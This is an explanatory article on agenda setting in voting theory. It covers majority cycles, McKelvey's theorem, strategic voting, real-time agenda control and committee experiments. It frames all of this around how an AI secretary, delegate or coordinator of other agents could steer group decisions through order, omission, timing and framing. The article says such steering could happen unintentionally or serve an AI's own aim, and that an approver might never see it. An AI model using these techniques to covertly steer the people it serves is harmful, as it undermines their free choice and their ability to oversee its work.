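# How an AI Could Steer Group Decisions Through Agenda, Timing and Framing

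## What is agenda setting, and how can it change a decision without a false statement?

Agenda setting, in the study of voting, is the power to decide which proposals a group votes on and in what order. Whoever holds that power can often change what the group decides, even when every member votes freely and nobody says anything untrue. Political scientists and economists have studied it since the 1940s, mostly as it applies to legislatures and committees. AI systems have now begun to draft agendas, summarise discussions and vote on people's behalf, and each of those jobs gives them some of the agenda setter's power.

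### A meeting of three trustees

Imagine a small charity with three trustees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a legacy large enough for one purpose. Two motions are on the table: repair the roof, or hire a caseworker. If both fail, the money stays in reserve. A motion that passes stands unless a later one replaces it. An AI assistant serves as secretary. It takes no part in the debate and has no vote; all it does is number the items. The trustees rank the three outcomes like this:

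| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | roof | caseworker | reserve |
| Second choice | caseworker | reserve | roof |
| Third choice | reserve | roof | caseworker |

Suppose the secretary lists the roof first. Ben and Chloe would both rather keep the money, so the motion fails two to one. The vote on hiring a caseworker comes next, and the charity hires one because Ana and Ben outvote Chloe.

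If the two items are swapped, the caseworker motion passes first, with the same two votes. The roof then comes up as a replacement for the caseworker, and Ana and Chloe both prefer it, so the charity repairs its roof. The trustees, their opinions and the text of the motions are the same in both meetings.

The minutes would also look normal. In the first meeting nobody votes on the roof against the caseworker, so nobody learns that a majority would have preferred the roof. The number of untested pairings grows quickly as options are added. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that a committee which votes on the winner of each round against the next proposal takes only *m* − 1 votes on *m* options, although *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairings exist.

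### The vocabulary

An *option* is anything the group could choose, and the trustees have three, counting the reserve. The *default*, or status quo, is the option that stands if the current proposal fails. For the trustees, it is the reserve at the first vote and the caseworker once that motion has passed. The *agenda* is the set of options together with the order and grouping in which the group votes on them. The *agenda setter*, here the secretary, is the person or AI system that decides what goes on the agenda and in what order.

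A group has a *majority preference* for one option over another when more members rank it higher, as two of the three trustees rank the roof above the caseworker. Majority preferences between pairs of options need not form a consistent ranking. As a group, the trustees prefer the roof to the caseworker, the caseworker to the reserve, and the reserve to the roof, which makes a *majority cycle*. This can happen even though each trustee's own ranking is consistent, because a different pair of trustees forms the majority each time.

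A *Condorcet winner*, named after the French Enlightenment philosopher who discovered such cycles, the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other in a two-way vote. The trustees have no Condorcet winner, but they would have one if Ben preferred the roof to idle money. The roof would then beat both rivals, even though only Ana would rank it first, and the secretary's numbering would no longer affect the result. As Miller explains, a Condorcet winner must enter the voting at some point, and it wins every vote after that.

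That holds for *sincere voting*, in which members back the option they like better at each step, as all three trustees did above. *Strategic voting* means looking ahead to where each vote leads. In the second meeting, a strategic Ben would see that if the caseworker motion passed, the caseworker would then lose to the roof, the outcome he likes least. He would therefore vote against the caseworker, even though it is his favourite. Both motions would fail, and he would get his second choice, the reserve. Order still matters if all three trustees look ahead, because the roof wins when its motion comes first and the reserve wins when the caseworker motion comes first.

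### What an agenda setter can alter

Order is only one lever. An agenda setter may also control which options the group votes on, when it votes, and in what words.

If the secretary leaves the roof off the list, the caseworker wins. This happens even in the variant where the roof is a Condorcet winner, because an option that would beat every other still can't win unless it is put to a vote. Timing can also change the result. If the meeting is held in a week when Ben is away, under a rule that a tied motion fails, both motions tie one to one and fail, whichever comes first. *Framing* is the choice among accurate ways of wording, grouping or summarising the same options. For example, the secretary could describe the same outcome as "keep the legacy in reserve" or "leave the caseworker's post vacant". If the post is already vacant, both descriptions are accurate, but a wavering trustee may respond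 to them differently.

Senators in ancient Rome disputed how options should be grouped for a vote. In *To Aristo*, Pliny the Younger described a Senate debate over the freedmen of Afranius Dexter, who had died violently, perhaps by suicide or perhaps killed by his household. Pliny proposed acquitting the freedmen, another senator proposed banishing them, and a third proposed executing them. The supporters of banishment and execution sat together, intending to defeat acquittal first and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny demanded that the Senate count the three camps separately, which favoured his camp because it was the largest.

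Pliny won the point of procedure but apparently lost the vote. The senator who had proposed death switched to banishment, and his followers went with him. Pliny's letter does not state the result, but Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, concludes that banishment prevailed, and offers illustrative shares of 45 per cent for acquittal, 25 for banishment and 30 for death. With those shares, acquittal would have won a three-way count even though 55 per cent of the senators opposed it. Banishment, the smallest camp, was probably the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. The death camp evidently preferred it to acquittal, and Pliny's remark that acquittal is closer to exile than to execution suggests that his side would have preferred it to death. If so, Pliny's three-way count would have defeated the Condorcet winner had the death camp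 not voted strategically.

### Riker's word for it

The secretary worked with the preferences the trustees already had. It didn't lie, which would have changed their beliefs about the facts, or persuade them, which would have changed what they wanted. If Ana had falsely said that the roof was about to collapse, the other trustees would have been voting on bad information. If Ben had convinced Chloe, with good arguments, that a caseworker would do more for the charity than a new roof, the caseworker would have won whatever the order of the votes.

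William Riker (1920–1993), an American political scientist who brought game theory into his field, coined the word *heresthetic* for this, from the Greek for choosing. Most scholars who modelled politics as rational choice took the institutional setting as given, but Riker studied how politicians arrange it for themselves (Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, 2001, *William Harrison Riker*). *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) contrasts heresthetic with rhetoric, which converts people by argument. Heresthetic works by "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly".

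His example was the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which spent much of a summer debating how to choose a president. Its initial plan had the national legislature choose. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted a president independent of the legislature, but they lacked the votes. On 17 July, the delegates rejected popular election by nine states to one and unanimously reaffirmed election by the legislature.

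The Convention was next due to consider the length of the president's term, seven years, and then a ban on serving twice. Houstoun of Georgia moved to postpone the question of the term, and Morris seconded. The ban therefore came up first, and the Convention struck it out on Houstoun's motion, six states to four. When the Convention returned to the term, McClurg of Virginia moved that the president serve "during good behavior", which in effect meant for life. Morris seconded that motion too.

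McClurg's motion failed, four states to six, but Riker thinks it achieved its purpose. Many delegates feared that a president who depended on the legislature for re-election would intrigue with its members. The ban on re-election had protected against this. With the ban gone, McClurg's motion presented life tenure as the remaining protection, which made election by the legislature look worse. Two days later the Convention reopened the matter and voted for electors instead, six states to three, with one delegation split. Riker argues that if the delegates had taken the questions in the regular order and fixed a long term first, they would almost certainly have kept the ban. Order can matter in this way even without a majority cycle, as long as people's views on one item depend on how they have settled another.

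Some delegates also voted strategically. Madison later wrote that no more than three or four delegates really favoured tenure during good behaviour, yet four states voted for it, which took at least ten delegates. Riker therefore estimates that at least six voted against their own preferences to put pressure on the other side.

The motions and tallies are on record, but the claim that anyone planned the sequence is an inference. Riker suspected that Morris had designed all of it, but admitted that he could not verify this and that Houstoun may simply have wanted to debate the term on its merits. The success ended on 24 July, when the Convention restored election by the legislature. The electoral college emerged only in September, from a committee on postponed matters.

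Riker attributed that ending partly to a cycle among three methods of election. The evidence for a cycle is weak, because one of its three links was a tie and the votes were taken a month apart, with some delegates gone by the second date. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie re-examined the historical cycles that Riker claimed to have found and rejected them. The reordering of 17 July does not depend on whether there was a cycle. Nor does Riker's observation that the list of options was never fixed, and that the winning method did not exist until the delegates had eliminated most of its rivals.

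### Where an AI can stand in a group

Morris seconded motions, made speeches and sat on a committee at the Convention, but he did not preside over it. An AI system can likewise influence a meeting's agenda without running the meeting, though running it is the most obvious way.

An *AI facilitator* runs or summarises a group's discussion and has no vote. The trustees' secretary is a simple example. A facilitator with a larger role would also propose when to close a debate and write the summary that members read before voting, so its choices of order, timing and wording could all affect the result. Much of this work looks clerical, and members may have little reason to check it.

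An *AI delegate* speaks, proposes or votes for a person or organisation. Its position is closer to McClurg's. It can propose a motion that cannot pass but changes how the group sees the next one, and it can vote as Ben did, against its client's favourite option, because of what that vote leads to. Unlike a facilitator that can only number other people's motions, it can also invent a new option.

An AI can also coordinate other AI agents by dividing up a task, collecting their proposals and deciding which ones go forward. Suppose ten agents each submit a plan, and the coordinator has them vote on two plans at a time, with each winner facing the next plan. The process ends after nine votes, so the agents compare only nine of the forty-five possible pairs. The coordinator can control which plans go to a vote, their order, and the default shown to the person who approves the result. That person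 may see only one plan and the default, with no sign that a different order would have produced a different plan.

In any of these positions, an AI may affect the outcome without anyone intending it. The trustees' secretary might list motions alphabetically, which puts "caseworker" before "roof", and as a result the charity repairs its roof. If the secretary does this at every meeting, it regularly favours some motions over others. That is *steering*, which means any systematic effect of the agenda setter or facilitator on the outcome, intended or not. The operator, meaning the company or person that deploys the assistant, could also have instructed it to use that order, or the model could choose the order to pursue an aim of its own that the roof repair happens to serve. The trustees would receive the same agenda in all three cases.

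## How can the order of votes decide the outcome?

The trustees' secretary changed a result by swapping two motions. With more options and more votes, an agenda setter can lead a group to an outcome that every member likes less than the one they already had. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Three voters choose among four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, with *z* as the initial default. A setter who has no vote makes all the proposals. As in the trustees' meeting, a proposal that passes becomes the new default. Political scientists call this format the amendment procedure.

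| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | *z* | *x* | *y* | *w* |
| Second choice | *w* | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| Third choice | *x* | *z* | *w* | *y* |
| Fourth choice | *y* | *w* | *x* | *z* |

Five of the six possible pairings split the voters two to one, with majorities preferring *y* to *z*, *x* to *y*, *w* to *x*, *z* to *x* and *y* to *w*. All three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

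### Three votes from *z* to *w*

Suppose first that the voters are sincere. The setter proposes *y*, which replaces *z* because voters 2 and 3 prefer it. The setter then proposes *x*, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to *y*. Finally, the setter proposes *w*, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to *x*. The setter stops there because *w* is the best possible result for the setter.

Each voter was on the winning side in two of the three votes, yet each finished one place lower in their own ranking than at the start. The setter used the majority cycle, in which *y* beats *z*, *x* beats *y*, *w* beats *x*, and *z* beats *w*. A motion to return to *z* would pass unanimously, but only the setter can make motions.

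### McKelvey's theorem

When a group chooses from a short list, cycles may or may not arise. In 1976 the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that for a large class of decisions, cycles are almost unavoidable and run through every possible outcome.

His theorem treats each option as a point in a space of two or more dimensions. For a budget proposal, one dimension could be the total and another the share for schools. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options lies closer to it. The theorem states that if every point would lose a majority vote to some other point, then any point can be reached from any other through a finite sequence in which each point defeats the one before. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

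The condition that no point is unbeaten almost always holds in two or more dimensions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain why in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, using median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. A point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, which would be a coincidence with an odd number of voters scattered across a plane.

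An example with three voters shows how the paths work. Their ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from the centre, so each side passes 1 unit from the centre. The default policy is at the centre. Its mirror image in the line through two of the corners is exactly as far from those two voters' ideals as the default is, so a point just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both, and they vote for it. This moves the policy almost 2 units from the centre. Repeating the step with a second side moves it to almost 3.5 units from the centre, and repeating it with the third moves it to almost 5.3 units, more than two and a half times as far from the centre as any voter's ideal.

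McKelvey concluded that an agenda setter could get any outcome, and he recognised most of the conditions this requires. Feld and colleagues list the conditions. The setter must know every voter's preferences. Voters must vote sincerely and act on even very slight preferences. The default must enter the voting first, and there must be no limit on the number of proposals or on how far each departs from the last.

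The limit on distance matters. In the triangle, the three moves measure about 2, 4 and 8 units, each in a very different direction, and a committee might well balk at the third. To measure how far a setter can move the policy, Feld and colleagues use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. In the triangle, this circle just touches all three sides and has a radius of 1. If the yolk has radius *r*, a setter can move the policy at most 2*kr* farther from the yolk's centre in *k* votes. Moving inward is easier, since a setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the default is.

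Suppose a committee will not consider a proposal more than six yolk radii away from the current policy. Once the policy is ten radii from the centre, the next vote can move it only about 0.6 of a radius farther out, less than a third as far as the setter could move it without the rule. At thirty radii, the next vote can move it only a tenth as far as it could without the rule. Feld and colleagues also expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in groups larger than three. McKelvey's path to an extreme outcome would then still exist, but it could take too many votes for any real meeting.

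### Voters who look ahead

The voters in the four-policy example could have protected themselves by considering where each vote would lead. Suppose they know one another's rankings, and the setter must publish a fixed agenda before the first vote.

If the setter publishes *y*, *x*, *w* again, the plan fails because strategic voters reason backwards from the last vote. There, *w* would defeat *x* but lose to *y* or *z*, so passing *x* at the second vote would lead to *w*, and rejecting it would keep *y*. Voters 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *w*, so they reject *x*, even though it is voter 2's favourite. The first vote is therefore a choice between *y* and *z*, which *y* wins, and the setter gets a third choice instead of a first.

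A shorter list, *x* then *y*, does better. At the second vote, *y* would defeat *z* but lose to *x*, so the first vote is really a choice between *x* and *y*, whatever is printed on the ballot paper. Voter 1 would much rather keep *z* than have either, but if she helps to reject *x*, she gets *y*, her last choice. She therefore votes for *x*, as does voter 2, and *x* survives the second vote.

No fixed agenda under the amendment procedure can get the setter a better outcome than *x*. To make a majority accept a policy that they like less than the default, the setter needs a threat, some third policy that will follow if they refuse. This third policy must be able to defeat the default, or the voters can ignore it. It must also be worse, for a majority, than the policy the setter wants. When the default is *z*, the only credible threat is *y*, because nothing else defeats *z*. That threat works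 for *x*, which a majority prefers to *y*, but not for *w*, which a majority likes even less than *y*.

The formal term for this is *covering*. One policy covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second, and every policy that defeats the first also defeats the second. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* defeats *w* and so does *y*, the only policy that defeats *z*. But *z* does not cover *x*, because *y* defeats *z* and loses to *x*. The American political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that with strategic voters and a fixed agenda, the setter can obtain only policies that the default does not cover, so the policy must be within two majority steps of the default. From *z*, it takes two steps to reach *x* and three to reach *w*.

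*Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), an early version of their paper, concludes that we learn little about a majority-rule institution by looking only at which options a majority prefers to others. The rules for building the agenda also matter. In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) worked out exactly which options can win a strategic vote under the amendment procedure, and showed that there can be fewer of them than the covering test suggests.

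How much protection this gives depends on the group. Shepsle and Weingast thought the constraint was loose, because in their examples a setter could usually get close to an ideal outcome. Feld and colleagues object that those examples had only three voters. When the agenda is fixed and voters are strategic, the final policy can lie at most 4*r* farther from the centre of the yolk than the default does, however long the list, and this is a small distance in a large group with a small yolk.

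Small procedural rules can tighten the limit or remove it. Anglo-American parliamentary practice normally puts the default to the vote last. The setter then needs a policy that beats the default directly, because the final vote is between the two and voters have no later votes to consider. In the example, only *y* qualifies. The *successive procedure*, under which the first proposal to pass ends the matter, can remove the limit. Suppose the setter lists *w* first, then *x*, then *y*. If the voters reach the last item, they will choose *y* over *z*. At the second item they would therefore choose *x* to avoid *y*, and at the first they choose *w* to avoid *x*. The list is McKelvey's staircase in reverse, and it works because voters look ahead. As Ali and colleagues point out, Miller had shown in 1977 that voting structures of this general kind can reach any policy at the end of a chain of majority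 steps.

### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

Many chairs never publish a binding agenda. They decide what to propose next after seeing how each vote goes, which is called *real-time agenda control*. It isn't obvious whether this makes a setter stronger. The setter can adapt but can no longer make credible threats, because voters know that in each round the setter will do whatever is best for the setter from that point on. The threat that got *x* passed under a fixed agenda depended on everyone knowing that *y* would come next.

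Ali and colleagues show that in the four-policy example the setter gains on balance, and gets *w* from fully strategic voters in three rounds. They again reason backward from the last round. With one round left, the setter proposes the best policy that can defeat the current default. This replaces *z* with *y*, *y* with *x*, and *x* with *w*, while *w* stays in place. Applying the same rule twice gives the outcome with two rounds left, and three times gives the outcome with three.

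| Current default | Outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

In the first round, the setter proposes *y*. If it passes, *y* becomes the default with two rounds left, which leads to *w*. If it fails, *z* remains the default with two rounds left, which leads to *x*. The voters are in effect choosing between *w* and *x*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*, so *y* passes.

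In the second round the setter proposes *x*. If it passes, the final round leads to *w*. If it fails, *y* stays in place with one round left, and the setter would then propose *x* again and win. The voters are therefore choosing between *w* and *x* again, and voters 1 and 3 pass the motion.

In the third round the setter proposes *w* against *x*, and the same two voters pass it.

The same proposals, in the same order, worked on sincere voters, but a new majority formed each time. When the voters are strategic, voters 1 and 3 pass all three motions together. Voter 1 votes for her last choice, *y*, in the first round, and voter 3 votes for hers, *x*, in the second.

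Voters 1 and 3 both prefer *z* to *w* and could together reject every proposal, but they can't keep *z* that way because neither can rely on the other in the last round. Voter 1 can foresee that if *z* were still the default then, the setter would propose *y* and voter 3 would accept it. An enforceable agreement between the two to reject every proposal would let them keep *z*. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken a setter.

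The setter could also skip the intermediate steps and propose *w* in the first round. The proposal would pass, since rejecting it leads to *x*. The minutes would then record a two-to-one vote for *w* over *z*, even though every member prefers *z* to *w*.

### When the setter can always find an improvement

The plan works because the setter can move from *z* to *y*, from *y* to *x*, and from *x* to *w*, each time with a majority's support. Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. They prove that for a finite list of *m* policies, with no ties in anyone's ranking and at least *m* − 1 rounds, the setter gets the favourite policy from every possible default if and only if the decision is manipulable. They assume that voters know everyone's preferences,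 vote as if their own vote were decisive, and know which round is the last. The last assumption matters a good deal, because if the group could keep reconsidering without limit, the setter in the example would get only *y*.

A slight change in preferences can break the condition. If voter 3 swaps her two lowest choices, so that she prefers *x* to *w*, then a majority does too. Once the group reaches *x*, nothing the setter prefers to *x* would pass, so the outcome is *x* however many rounds there are.

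When the condition fails, a setter may do better with a fixed agenda than by choosing each proposal as voting proceeds. In a second example from Ali and colleagues, the setter has the same ranking and *z* is again the default, but a majority now prefers *x* to *w*, *x* to *z* and *w* to *y*. If the setter publishes a list of *w* followed by *y*, *w* passes because rejecting it would lead to *y*. Without the list, voters can predict that after rejecting *w* they would be offered *x* instead of *y*, because the setter prefers *x* and it would pass. The majority prefers *x* to *w*, so it rejects *w*.

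Ali and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, again assuming that voters prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point. Their proof looks for a small change to the current policy that both the setter and a majority would welcome.

A sphere centered on the setter's ideal point passes through *p*, and a flat plane touches the sphere at *p*. A short step from *p* along this plane leaves the setter almost no worse off. If *p* is 10 units from the setter's ideal, a step of 0.1 increases the distance by only about 0.0005.

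A majority almost always supports some such step. Each voter has a direction in the plane in which they would most like to move. If a line is drawn through *p* in one voter's preferred direction, at most one other voter's preferred direction lies along it, unless the ideal points line up in an unusual way. With an odd number *n* of voters, at least *n* − 2 therefore want to move to one side of the line or the other, and at least (*n* − 1)/2 of them want the same side. A step to that side, tilted slightly in the first voter's direction, pleases all of them and the first voter, who together form a majority.

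The setter then bends the step slightly off the plane, towards the setter's ideal. The setter's gain from the bend is proportional to its size and easily exceeds the tiny loss from the step. If the bend is small enough, the majority is still better off than at *p*.

In two dimensions the touching plane is a line, so there are only two directions to move along it. If equal numbers of voters favor each direction and the remaining voter prefers to stay at *p*, neither direction has a majority. This happens whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points span. In the *Online Appendix to “Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature”*, Ali and colleagues give an example with three voters where the setter is stuck in this way at a whole stretch of policies between one voter's ideal and the setter's own. These policies form only a line, but a wide range of starting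 points lead to them. In one dimension, the setter is stuck at every policy between the median voter's ideal and the setter's own.

Real-time control differs most from a fixed agenda when the group largely agrees. Suppose the voters' ideal points lie close together and the setter's is far away. With a fixed agenda and strategic voters, the setter can move the policy only a little from the default, and the closer the voters are to agreement, the less it moves. With real-time control in three dimensions, the setter eventually gets a policy as close to its own ideal point as it wants.

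The setter may need many rounds, though. Each policy in the path that Ali and colleagues describe defeats the one before it, so the limit from Feld and colleagues applies, and *k* votes move the policy at most 2*kr* outward, where *r* is the radius of the yolk. If the yolk has a radius of 1 and the setter's ideal lies 40 units from the centre, a setter who starts at the centre needs at least twenty rounds. The guarantee also doesn't extend to short lists. When a group chooses among a handful of separate options, some sets of preferences make the decision manipulable and others don't, and neither kind is rare.

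### Adding issues and money

A setter who can get no further on a decision with one or two dimensions can add another issue. Suppose a board is settling the budget and start date of a project, and no further change to either would pass. The setter could reopen the size of the project office and put all three questions into a single motion. This works even if the office is already the size the setter wants, because the setter can concede a little on it to gain ground on the budget and the date, then win the concession back in a later round. After enough rounds, the setter has gained on the budget and the date and given up nothing on the office.

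The setter can get its way faster when the votes are about dividing money. Suppose three voters have 30 pounds each, and the setter, who has nothing, can propose any division of the 90. The setter first proposes to take all of voter 1's money, give a penny each to voters 2 and 3, and keep the rest. Sincere voters pass this two to one. The second proposal takes everything from voter 2 and gives a penny each to voters 1 and 3. The third takes everything from voter 3 and gives a penny each to voters 1 and 2. After these pass too, the setter has all but three pence.

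Strategic voters can't prevent this either. Ali and colleagues prove that when a decision involves freely transferable benefits, three rounds are enough for the setter to get everything under simple majority rule, or any rule that requires up to a two-thirds majority, however many voters there are. If *q* of *n* voters must agree, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, so five rounds are enough when twelve of fifteen voters must agree. The result holds unless the rule gives some voter a veto.

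The same reasoning applies to any decision that the setter can bundle with side payments, including one the setter could not manipulate without them. The setter doesn't pay anyone in equilibrium, because being able to offer payments to a different majority in each round is enough. When the motions concern public projects, Ali and colleagues find that the setter's best package includes every project, even those that cost more than they are worth, at the voters' expense.

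### Power without a cycle

All the setter's victories so far have relied on majorities that contradict one another. When voters disagree only about how much of something they want, majorities don't contradict one another, but the setter can still have a great deal of power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that puts a single budget to the voters. If they reject it, a default budget set by law takes effect. Each voter has an ideal budget and is less happy the further the actual budget is above or below it. The body wants the largest budget that will pass.

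Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 50, the default is 20, and preferences are symmetric, so that voters mind a budget that is 30 too high as much as one that is 30 too low. The median voter is then indifferent between 20 and 80, and prefers 79 to 20. Everyone who wants a larger budget than the median voter also prefers 79 to 20, and together they form a majority. The setter can therefore pass a budget of almost 80, although a majority would prefer 50 to 79 if they could vote on it. The median voter can't hold out for 50 because only the setter can propose it.

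The further the default is below the median voter's ideal, the larger the budget the setter can pass. For a default *d* below the median ideal *m*, the limit is 2*m* − *d*, so cutting the default from 20 to 10 raises the limit from 80 to 90. If the default is 50, the median ideal, the setter gains nothing, because the median voter and everyone who wants less will reject any increase. A default of 60 would also stand, because no larger budget could pass and the setter would not propose a smaller one.

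Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters may be better off when a board can raise some tax without their approval than when it needs their approval for all of it, because in the second case rejecting the budget means having no service. Zero-base budgeting, a reform under discussion in Congress at the time, would have required agencies to justify their whole budgets at regular intervals. Romer and Rosenthal warn that it could lead to larger budgets, because the threat of a zero budget would strengthen any agency that the legislature was unwilling to close. They propose testing their model in Oregon, where the amount a school district could levy without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should later have larger budgets, other things being equal.

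The arithmetic of 20, 50 and 80 relies on symmetric preferences. If preferences are not symmetric, the median voter might not set the limit. Romer and Rosenthal give an example where three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge, and the voter whose approval matters changes four times as the condition of the old bridge improves.

Extra rounds would not help this setter, because once a budget of almost 80 is in place, no larger one can pass and the setter does not want a smaller one. The setter's power comes entirely from deciding what voters can compare with the default, not from the order of the votes.

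### Where order makes no difference

In the budget model, 50 is a Condorcet winner, and it loses only because the setter leaves it off the agenda. If the setter included it, sincere voters comparing the options two at a time would choose it whatever the order of the votes, for the reason Miller gives.

Under a fixed agenda with the amendment procedure, strategic voters would choose the Condorcet winner too, provided they know one another's preferences. If the Condorcet winner is still in contention at the last vote, it wins. At the vote before that, a majority will therefore vote to keep it in contention, because they prefer it to the outcome of the other branch. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, back to the first.

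A Condorcet winner is safest when it is the default, because the setter cannot leave the default off the agenda. If voter 3 in the four-policy example swapped her top two choices, ranking *z* above *y*, policy *z* would defeat every rival. The setter could not then move the group away from *z* with any of the procedures described here, because a majority of sincere voters would reject any first step and the setter would have no credible threat to make to strategic voters. This is also why the budget-maximiser gains nothing when the default is 50.

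Strategic voting gives less protection when committee members are unsure of one another's preferences. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* analyses such committees, where a Condorcet winner can lose even if almost every member likes it best. The two-step limit on fixed agendas can also fail. The setter's knowledge is a separate matter, and some agenda strategies don't require the setter to predict the votes.

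Real-time control can give the setter everything both when voters consider only the current vote and when they foresee the whole sequence. Most real voters presumably look some way ahead but not all the way, and Ali and colleagues doubt that the result simply extends to them. They suspect that the outcome depends on exactly how voters fall short of full foresight, and on whether they all fall short in the same way.

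## Do real committees follow a well-chosen agenda?

In theory, an agenda setter does very well against voters who consider only the current motion, and also against voters who foresee the whole sequence if the setter can control the agenda in real time. Real committee members are somewhere in between. Economists and political scientists have run experiments on committees since the 1970s, and one of the first cases was a real meeting in which two of the researchers had a stake.

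### The flying club

The lawyer Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), preliminary meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. It asked Levine and Plott to devise an orderly way of doing so, and they designed the agenda to produce the fleet they preferred.

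To do that, they needed to know what the other members wanted. According to Palfrey's survey of laboratory research on voting, *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014), they got a rough idea from the discussion at earlier meetings and from knowing members personally. After the decision, they sent out a questionnaire to get fuller information.

A few hundred fleets are far too many to compare two at a time. Levine and Plott studied agendas that instead split a choice into a series of questions. Palfrey gives the example of three economists choosing a restaurant. They vote first on whether it should be expensive or cheap, then on whether it should serve Italian or American food.

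The order of such questions matters because each answer removes every option that doesn't fit it, and members must answer the early questions before they know the later answers. If price comes first, diners who want different food can vote together for a cheap restaurant and disagree about the food only later, whereas if food comes first, they oppose each other from the first vote.

The club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott wanted, even though, as Palfrey notes, another fleet was a Condorcet winner. But a single meeting can't prove that the agenda made the difference, because nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda.

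### Twenty-one voters and five options

Levine and Plott could change the agenda in the laboratory and keep everything else the same. In each of their groups, 21 participants chose one of five options, A to E, by majority vote. Each participant's pay depended on which option won, and every group had the same payoff table. A majority preferred A to each of the other options, so A was the Condorcet winner. E would lose to any other option. The remaining three formed a cycle, in which B beat C, C beat D, and D beat B.

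One research assistant chaired the meeting and another recorded it. Participants could talk about their preferences in general terms but could not name the sums at stake, make threats or offer each other money. The rules also barred straw votes on later agenda questions.

Palfrey reproduces one of the agendas. The group first chose between two bundles, one containing A and B, the other C, D and E. If the A and B bundle won, the group held a final vote between A and B. If the other bundle won, the group voted on whether to take C or go on to a final vote between D and E.

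Voters who knew one another's preferences and looked ahead would have chosen A here. D would win the last vote against E, so the vote before it is effectively between C and D, which C wins. The larger bundle therefore leads to C and the smaller one to A, which a majority prefers. The same backward reasoning gives A under every agenda in the series.

Levine and Plott tried four agendas, most of them designed to produce an option other than A. Three produced the intended option, but the group using the fourth chose A instead. It was also the only group that had held a straw vote on later steps in the agenda, which let members see how those votes would go.

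### Predicting a vote between bundles

A Condorcet winner wins when the group compares options two at a time and everyone votes sincerely. In these experiments it could lose, because the early votes were between bundles of options. Sincere voting has no obvious meaning when the choice is between "A or B" and "C, D or E", so Levine and Plott assumed that each person follows one of three rules. A hopeful voter compares the best option in each bundle, and a cautious voter compares the worst. An averaging voter treats every option in a bundle as equally likely and picks the bundle with the higher average payoff.

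Suppose a participant would earn 12 dollars from C, 7 from A, 5 from B, 2 from D and 1 from E, and must choose between a bundle of A and B and a bundle of C, D and E. If she is hopeful, she votes for the larger bundle because it contains C. If she is cautious, she votes for the smaller one because its worst option pays 5 dollars, while the worst in the larger bundle pays 1. If she compares averages, she also votes for the smaller bundle, which averages 6 dollars against 5, even though her favourite is in the larger one. An agenda setter can exploit this by bundling a popular option with ones that its supporters strongly dislike.

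Levine and Plott ran pilot experiments to estimate how common each rule was. Those estimates and the table of payoffs let them predict the vote at each stage and look for a set of bundles that would eliminate everything except their target.

Luck doesn't easily explain the result. If each group had picked one of the five options at random, the chance of hitting the target at least three times out of four would be about 3 per cent. Still, only one group used each agenda. The model also tended to predict narrower victories than the groups produced, so it was wrong about the voters in some way even when it predicted the right winner.

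The explanation for the fourth group's choice came after the fact. It is plausible, because well-informed voters should have chosen A. But no comparison group was given the same agenda and kept from holding a straw vote, so the model may simply have failed for that set of bundles.

Palfrey's broader objection is that participants in the other groups knew their own payoffs but almost nothing about anyone else's, so they could not work out where each branch of the agenda led. They understandably fell back on rules of thumb. He therefore thinks the experiments do not count against the theory of strategic voting, which assumes that voters have this information. The experiments are still evidence about the many meetings where people arrive without knowing what the others want. Cohen and colleagues obtained broadly similar results in 1978 with more agendas that divided a question into parts.

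### Learning to look ahead

In a 1988 experiment, Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson removed any uncertainty about how the other members would vote. Each committee had one human member and four computerised ones. The human knew how the programs ranked the options and that they would vote sincerely at every stage, so an attentive participant could work out the result of every possible sequence of votes. The agendas had four, six or eight options, which took three, five or seven votes.

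Sincere outcomes were more common than strategic ones in all three. The share of strategic outcomes did not fall steadily as agendas got longer, and it was highest with six options, but longer agendas did produce more outcomes that fitted neither pattern. Participants had practised about five times on average, without pay, and those who practised more were no more likely to vote strategically. Palfrey worries that telling participants the programs vote sincerely may have suggested that they should do the same.

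In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) had groups of nine human voters meet ten times each, with a much shorter agenda. Each member held one of three rankings of the options.

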